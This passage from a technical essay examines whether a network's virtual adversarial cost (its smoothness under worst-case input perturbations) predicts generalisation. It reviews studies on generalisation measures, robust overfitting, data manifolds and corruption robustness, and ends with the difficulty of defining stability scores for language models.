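The worst direction predicts better than a random one here, but these perturbations change the weights rather than the input, so the virtual adversarial cost can't be inferred from them. The third row is closer to input smoothness because it uses the loose upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant described earlier. Its negative correlation means that networks with a higher bound generalised better. Depth explains much of this, because deeper networks had smaller gaps and multiplying more layers' stretches together usually gives a larger bound. The result is evidence against the bound as a score, but not necessarily against local smoothness.

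### Average performance and worst cases

Because an average can hide consistent failures, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, examined each comparison separately. They took two combinations of settings that differed in one respect, such as having two layers or three, trained ten networks with each, and checked how often a measure correctly predicted which of two networks would have the larger generalisation gap. If a measure is always right in 99 such comparisons and always wrong in one, its average error is 1% but its worst-case error is 100%.

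A test of 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using about 1.6 million pairs of networks, found that every measure was wrong every time in at least one comparison. Most measures predicted the effect of more training data well, but all predicted the effects of changes in depth and width poorly. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) also found complete failures for many measures on medical images.

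Noise can also distort the results. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the difference between the two networks' generalisation gaps was too small to distinguish from chance. Of 4,000 comparisons of width, only 328 remained. A study that keeps such pairs scores its measures partly on noise. The same problem affects the MNIST hybrids in the previous section, whose test errors often differ by only about 0.1 percentage points.

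Requiring a measure to work in every comparison is a very strict standard. A measure that works for most choices of learning rate or dropout could still be useful to someone choosing between a few similar networks. But VAT and a ladder network differ in several ways at once, so good average performance in other comparisons would be weak evidence that the virtual adversarial cost works for comparing these two.

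### A competition with perturbation-based entries

In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to find measures that predict generalisation. Entrants received trained networks and their training data, and had to rank the networks by generalisation gap without seeing the test data. The competition covered 550 networks in eight tasks, and each task had one image set and many combinations of settings. All the networks had nearly the same training loss, close to zero, so ranking them by gap was almost the same as ranking them by test error.

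Several of the best entries measured how networks respond to changed inputs. The winners combined two measures, how well a network's hidden layers separate the classes and how accurately the network classifies "mixup" images, which are weighted averages of two training images. The runners-up measured robustness to transformations of the training images. After the competition, *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) used the same networks to test measures based on how accuracy falls as the perturbation grows.

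These perturbations are larger and more structured than those in the virtual adversarial cost, and they don't come from a search for the worst direction. Most of these entries also measure accuracy, which requires labels. So their success supports a general link between stability and generalisation, but not the virtual adversarial cost in particular. Another entry, *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), found that the best measure differed from task to task.

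The competition scored measures by conditional mutual information, which is how much information a measure's ranking of the networks gives about their true ranking once certain settings are known. This score ignores the direction of the relationship, so a measure that consistently ranks networks in reverse can score as well as one that ranks them correctly. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the bound from the layers' largest stretches scored well on this criterion despite its negative correlation.

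*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) reports the most relevant test for the virtual adversarial cost. It estimates the input margin, the L2 distance from an image to the nearest point where the network's predicted class changes, for up to 5,000 correctly classified training images per network. Like the virtual adversarial cost, the margin depends on the most sensitive direction. The estimate is the difference between two class scores divided by the length of that difference's gradient. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so confidence alone can't affect the result.

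For most tasks, input margins did not predict generalisation. Mouton and colleagues then measured margins using only perturbations along the directions in which the training images vary most, with three to eight directions per data set. These constrained margins predicted generalisation well and generally outperformed other margin measures, including those measured at hidden layers.

Their explanation is that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction along which real images don't vary. The border pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are black in every training image. A network may be very sensitive to those pixels without making any more mistakes on new digits. The virtual adversarial cost has the same weakness, because its search can change any pixel. One could constrain it in the same way by keeping, after each power iteration, only the part of the perturbation along the main directions.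 Judging by the evidence on margins, this version would be more likely to predict test error than the original.

### Smoothness with and without a penalty

Smoothness may track generalisation when it arises from ordinary training but not when a penalty imposes it, which would reconcile these results. Novak and colleagues didn't train their networks to be smooth. Whatever made one network smoother than another, such as its architecture or optimiser, may also have made it more accurate. A penalty can lower the measured sensitivity without changing that common cause.

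Dziugaite and colleagues give a similar example with a linear classifier. A bound on its error may depend on the length of its weight vector, and in ordinary training that length may track the error well. But doubling the weights after training doubles the length without changing any of the classifier's answers. The length is a by-product of the data and the training method, so changing it directly needn't change the error.

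The results so far fit this explanation only in part:

| Study | Training | Perturbations | Do smoother networks generalise better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | ordinary | random, infinitesimal | yes |
| Forouzesh and colleagues | ordinary | random noise | lower test loss, but not lower test error on MNIST |
| Mouton and colleagues | ordinary | nearest boundary, any direction | mostly no |
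| Mouton and colleagues | ordinary | nearest boundary, main directions of the data | yes |
| *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* | mostly designed for smoothness or robustness | worst direction | on MNIST only |

The third row is the main difficulty because the competition's networks differed in ordinary settings such as depth and dropout, yet their worst-case margins mostly failed to predict generalisation. The direction of the perturbation may therefore matter more than whether a penalty caused the smoothness. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most networks tolerate a lot of random noise but are vulnerable to tiny adversarial perturbations.

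VAT is another difficulty for this explanation, because it imposes smoothness and often lowers test error. The explanation would have to allow that smoothness penalties can help at moderate strength, especially with few labels. It would then need to predict how smooth a network can get before smoothness stops correlating with accuracy.

A penalty that fails to improve generalisation does not prove that smoothness is irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues point out that a penalty can make training harder, so a poor result may have nothing to do with the measure. Gradient regularisation on CIFAR-10 may be an example, as training accuracy reached only 94.9%. Ordinary training might also make the network smooth enough already, so that a penalty adds nothing.

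An experiment could separate these possibilities by training a few hundred networks to the same training loss, both without a smoothness penalty and with one at several strengths. After adjusting each network's temperature, it would use the same images to measure the virtual adversarial cost, the average divergence under random perturbations of the same radius, and the cost along the main directions of the data. If the virtual adversarial cost predicted test error only among the networks trained without a penalty, the explanation based on the penalty would be right. If it failed in both groups while one of the other measures succeeded in both, the direction of the perturbation would be the better explanation.

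A more direct test would start with two ordinary networks, one with a low virtual adversarial cost and one with a high cost, and retrain the second with a penalty just strong enough to bring its cost down to the first one's. If smoothness itself causes better generalisation, this should remove much of the difference in test error. If the difference stays the same over many such pairs, the low cost was only a by-product of whatever made the first network in each pair accurate.

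## Does smoothness carry over to new inputs and other kinds of change?

A virtual adversarial cost measures a network's smoothness at particular inputs, under perturbations of one norm and one radius. Someone choosing between networks usually also wants to know how stable each one's predictions will be on new images or blurred photographs.

### Training images and unseen images

A network can be smooth around its training images but not elsewhere. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are far enough apart that a flexible network could keep its output constant within the usual L∞ radius of 0.031 around every training image and still change sharply between those regions. Its average virtual adversarial cost over the training images would be zero at that radius. New images are rarely that close to a training image, so this zero would not limit the cost over new images.

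Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training produces a milder form of this. When they lowered the learning rate after 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, the adversarial error on test images briefly fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, extra epochs rarely do much harm. The table gives adversarial test errors in per cent.

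| Data set | Norm and radius | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Picking the best epoch by its test error flatters the third column slightly, but this can't explain the gap. When Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop, the error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best epoch of the same run. (This was a separate experiment on CIFAR-10.)

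TRADES overfits in the same way. Its adversarial error on CIFAR-10 rose from a low of 44.1% to 50.6% by the end of training. The TRADES penalty is nearly the same as the virtual adversarial cost, so the cost could well keep falling on training images while it rises on test images. This is an inference, because Rice and colleagues counted mistakes and didn't measure divergences. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that this overfitting is more severe at larger radii and less pronounced at 2/255.

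VAT may be partly protected because it also learns from unlabelled images. Rice and colleagues tried weight decay and several kinds of data augmentation, and none of them alone clearly improved on early stopping. The exception was adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, which lowered the error to 40.2% when combined with early stopping. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes low adversarial error in training alongside high error in testing as a persistent challenge.

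The cost should therefore be averaged over images that none of the networks trained on. In semi-supervised learning, this also excludes the unlabelled training images, because VAT minimises the cost on those. Fresh images are easy to find because they don't need labels. The networks should also be at comparable stages of training. Shinoda and colleagues probably scored their networks before the learning rate fell, and Rice and colleagues saw robustness change most just after that point.

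### Directions in which real images don't vary

Even at a new image, the worst perturbation may point in a direction along which real images don't vary. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel suspected this when input margins failed to predict generalisation. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested the idea in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, using images whose possible variations they knew exactly.

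Stutz and colleagues generated pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The pictures this process can produce form a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the 784 pixels. One search for mistakes could change any pixel by up to 0.3. Another, the on-manifold search, could change only the shift, shear, scale and rotation, so its result was always another valid picture of the same letter. For handwritten digits, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold with generative models.

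The ordinary perturbations were almost perpendicular to the manifold of valid pictures. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the valid picture closest to a perturbed letter, they nearly always got the original back.

They explain this by assuming that a well-trained network's loss is nearly constant along the manifold. A similar argument applies to the virtual adversarial cost at small radii. Suppose the output distribution doesn't change when the input moves a little in a direction t along the manifold. Then Ht = 0, where H is the matrix of second derivatives from the definition of the cost. Since H is symmetric and Hu₁ = λ₁u₁,

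$$\lambda_1\, t^{\top}u_1 = t^{\top}Hu_1 = (Ht)^{\top}u_1 = 0$$

so unless λ₁ is zero, the worst direction u₁ is at right angles to the manifold. The better a network has learned how real images vary, the more its cost measures sensitivity to changes that real images never undergo.

Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five for each training set size. More images lowered both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold search. The success rate of the ordinary search hardly changed, except for adversarially trained networks. This is expected because a misclassified image on the manifold is a test error that happened not to be sampled. An image off the manifold has zero probability, so the network's answer to it can't affect the test error.

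The link between on-manifold mistakes and test error was weaker for clothing images, where the generative model was less accurate. More importantly here, Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary robustness was independent of test error when only the amount of training data changed. Different training methods gave different combinations of robustness and test error, so the result doesn't settle how VAT should compare with a ladder network.

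They also object that, in the example from Tsipras and colleagues where no classifier can be both accurate and robust, the perturbation changes the correct label. With the numbers used earlier (10,000 weak features and η = 0.03), the perturbed weak features typically make the odds about 3.5 million to one in favour of the opposite label, even counting the first feature. A classifier that keeps its original answer is therefore smooth but almost certainly wrong under the data distribution.

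If this account is right, training against ordinary perturbations forces a network to learn noise patterns as well as the task. That would explain why adversarially trained networks needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary ones. Training against on-manifold perturbations lowered the test error, especially when there were few images. One could compute an on-manifold version of the virtual adversarial cost by searching over the settings of a generative model. In principle it would predict test error better, but it would depend on how good the generative model is.

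The worst directions are sometimes useful, though. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained a network on medical images, then gave each correctly classified training image a random new label and perturbed it by at most 4/255 per pixel to make the network predict that label. To a person, the perturbed images look unchanged but mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images and their new labels correctly classified 59% of ordinary test images of tissue, against 11% by chance, and 82% of ordinary test chest X-rays, against 50% by chance. If the perturbations had been exactly at right angles to the manifold, they should have taught the new network nothing about real images. Some of the patterns that a smoothness penalty suppresses must therefore occur in real images and help to identify them.

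### Larger perturbations and another network's perturbations

For each image in the comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, Miyato and colleagues computed one virtual adversarial perturbation from each network, and both networks classified both altered images. The network trained with VAT changed its classification less often than the other when the images were still recognisable, but more often when they no longer were.

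At a radius of about 0.1, people can hardly see the change, and at about 1 they can still just recognise the images. Miyato and colleagues consider the reversal at larger radii an advantage of VAT and call its behaviour more "natural".

That seems reasonable, but switching to another label isn't right either. A network should probably be unsure about a ruined picture, and they counted labels without measuring confidence. Search failures at large radii could also make the other network look steadier than it is. Taken at face value, though, the result shows that which of two real networks is smoother can depend on the radius.

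The source of the perturbations matters too. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 networks and found that perturbations computed from adversarially trained networks fool other networks more often than perturbations from ordinary ones. If the same is true of VAT, the two sets of altered images were not equally hard to classify. The finding also suggests that the checks described earlier would improve if the perturbations borrowed to test a score came from a robust network.

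### Blur, noise and new sources of images

Smoothness in the worst direction should also help against random noise. For a linear score, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every pixel typically changes the score as much as a worst-case perturbation of length 0.1. On CIFAR-10, that noise has a length of about 5.5, so protection against small worst-case perturbations extends to much larger random ones. The effects of blur and contrast changes are harder to predict, because these changes alter many pixels together and may line up with a sensitive direction.

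In their medical study, Mouton and colleagues tested this with TRADES, using images altered by noise, blur, contrast changes, compression and other corruptions. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, in per cent.

| Images | Ordinary training, original images | TRADES, original images | Ordinary training, corrupted images | TRADES, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
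| Tissue samples (PathMNIST) | 88.55 | 76.08 | 24.89 | 45.78 |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | 82.90 | 72.60 | 27.72 | 60.90 |

TRADES lowered accuracy on the original images but raised it on corrupted ones for four of the five data sets, all except the chest X-rays. Mouton and colleagues note that training the ordinary networks on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap. They didn't compute a virtual adversarial cost, but the TRADES networks were presumably much smoother. If so, the network with the lower cost would have been less accurate on clean images and usually more accurate on corrupted ones.

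Training on corruptions directly gives narrower protection. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that networks trained further on blurred ImageNet images improved on new blurred images but hardly changed on noisy ones, while networks trained further on noisy images showed the reverse.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares TRADES, which penalises changes in the output distribution, with ordinary adversarial training, which uses perturbed images with their true labels. It does so on a much larger scale, with 40 pretrained networks and six data sets. Both methods used the same search to find L∞ perturbations for training, and the tests covered clean images, adversarial perturbations in three norms and 11 common corruptions. TRADES did better overall, especially in large networks, so the benefits of its penalty seem to carry over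 at least as well as those of ordinary adversarial training.

All these corruptions are artificial, whereas a new hospital or a different camera changes images in ways that no one has written a formula for. The *Guide* cites 2020 work by Taori and colleagues that found only a weak correlation between robustness to artificial corruptions and robustness to natural changes in the data. It also cites later work by Laugros and colleagues that found a much stronger correlation when the tests cover many types of corruption. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) reports a finding that adversarial training even reduces robustness to natural changes on some data sets.

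Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 706 robust networks in *OODRobustBench* and found that adversarial robustness fell when the data changed, by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 networks trained for the L∞ norm, 31% for CIFAR-10 with L2 and 24% for ImageNet with L∞. But they also reported an almost perfect linear trend between robustness on the original data and on the changed data. A smoothness score measured on familiar images may therefore overstate smoothness on unfamiliar ones but still rank the networks in roughly the right order. These results are about adversarial error in networks trained to be robust, and it is unknown whether they hold for the virtual adversarial cost of a ladder network or a network with dropout.

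### Stable predictions and stable explanations

Users sometimes want a network's explanations to be stable as well as its predictions. A common way to explain a prediction about an image is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the score of the predicted label. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made saliency maps concentrate on fewer pixels and change less when random noise was added to the image. But relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's scores, got worse. Lower values are better, and for gradient maps it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10.

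Part of this may come from how the measure is calculated. It divides by the change in the scores, so a network whose scores change less can do worse even if its maps are no less stable than before. The worse result didn't seem to lower people's trust in the maps. In a study with 65 graduate students, the average trust rating on a five-point scale was 2.02 for maps from ordinary networks and 3.08 for maps from adversarially trained ones. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal values improved relative output stability and raised the trust rating slightly, to 3.14.

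The two kinds of stability still differ. At small radii, the virtual adversarial cost depends on the first derivatives of the output, while the stability of a gradient map depends on the second derivatives of the score. The three linear classifiers from earlier have perfectly stable gradient maps, since each classifier's map is the same at every input with the same predicted label, but their costs at a radius of 0.1 range from 0.000045 to 0.073.

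### When distance is hard to define

The L2 norm is a poor guide to how much an image has changed. Moving a vertical white stroke, 20 pixels high and one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. This perturbation has a length of 6.3, outside the radius of 5 that Shinoda and colleagues used. Erasing a ten-pixel bar from the top of a 7 could turn it into a 1, but that perturbation has a length of only 3.2. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list alternatives, including distances along the data manifold, measures of what people can perceive, and the Wasserstein distance. For images, the Wasserstein distance can measure how far brightness has to move, which makes a small sideways shift a small change.

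Text has no obvious norm for measuring the size of a change. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) proposes a stability score that resembles the virtual adversarial cost. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The score compares these distributions before and after a small change to the input. It uses bounded measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The bound prevents a single token whose probability drops almost to zero from dominating the result, which can happen with the KL divergence.

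Maloyan gives two reasons why methods for images are difficult to transfer to language models. The first is that tokens are discrete, so a gradient search can't move from one word to another in tiny steps. One can perturb the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but most perturbed vectors correspond to no token, which is an extreme case of leaving the data manifold. The second reason is that the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from a medical question changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word.

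The other difficulty is that each token depends on the ones before it. A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris is the capital" to one wording of the question and "The capital is Paris" to another. The answers agree, but comparing the distributions token by token could show a large divergence from the first token on. Giving the model the same preceding answer tokens in both cases avoids this, but the score then describes answers the model might not have written. Any such score also requires deciding beforehand which changes in wording should leave the answer the same.
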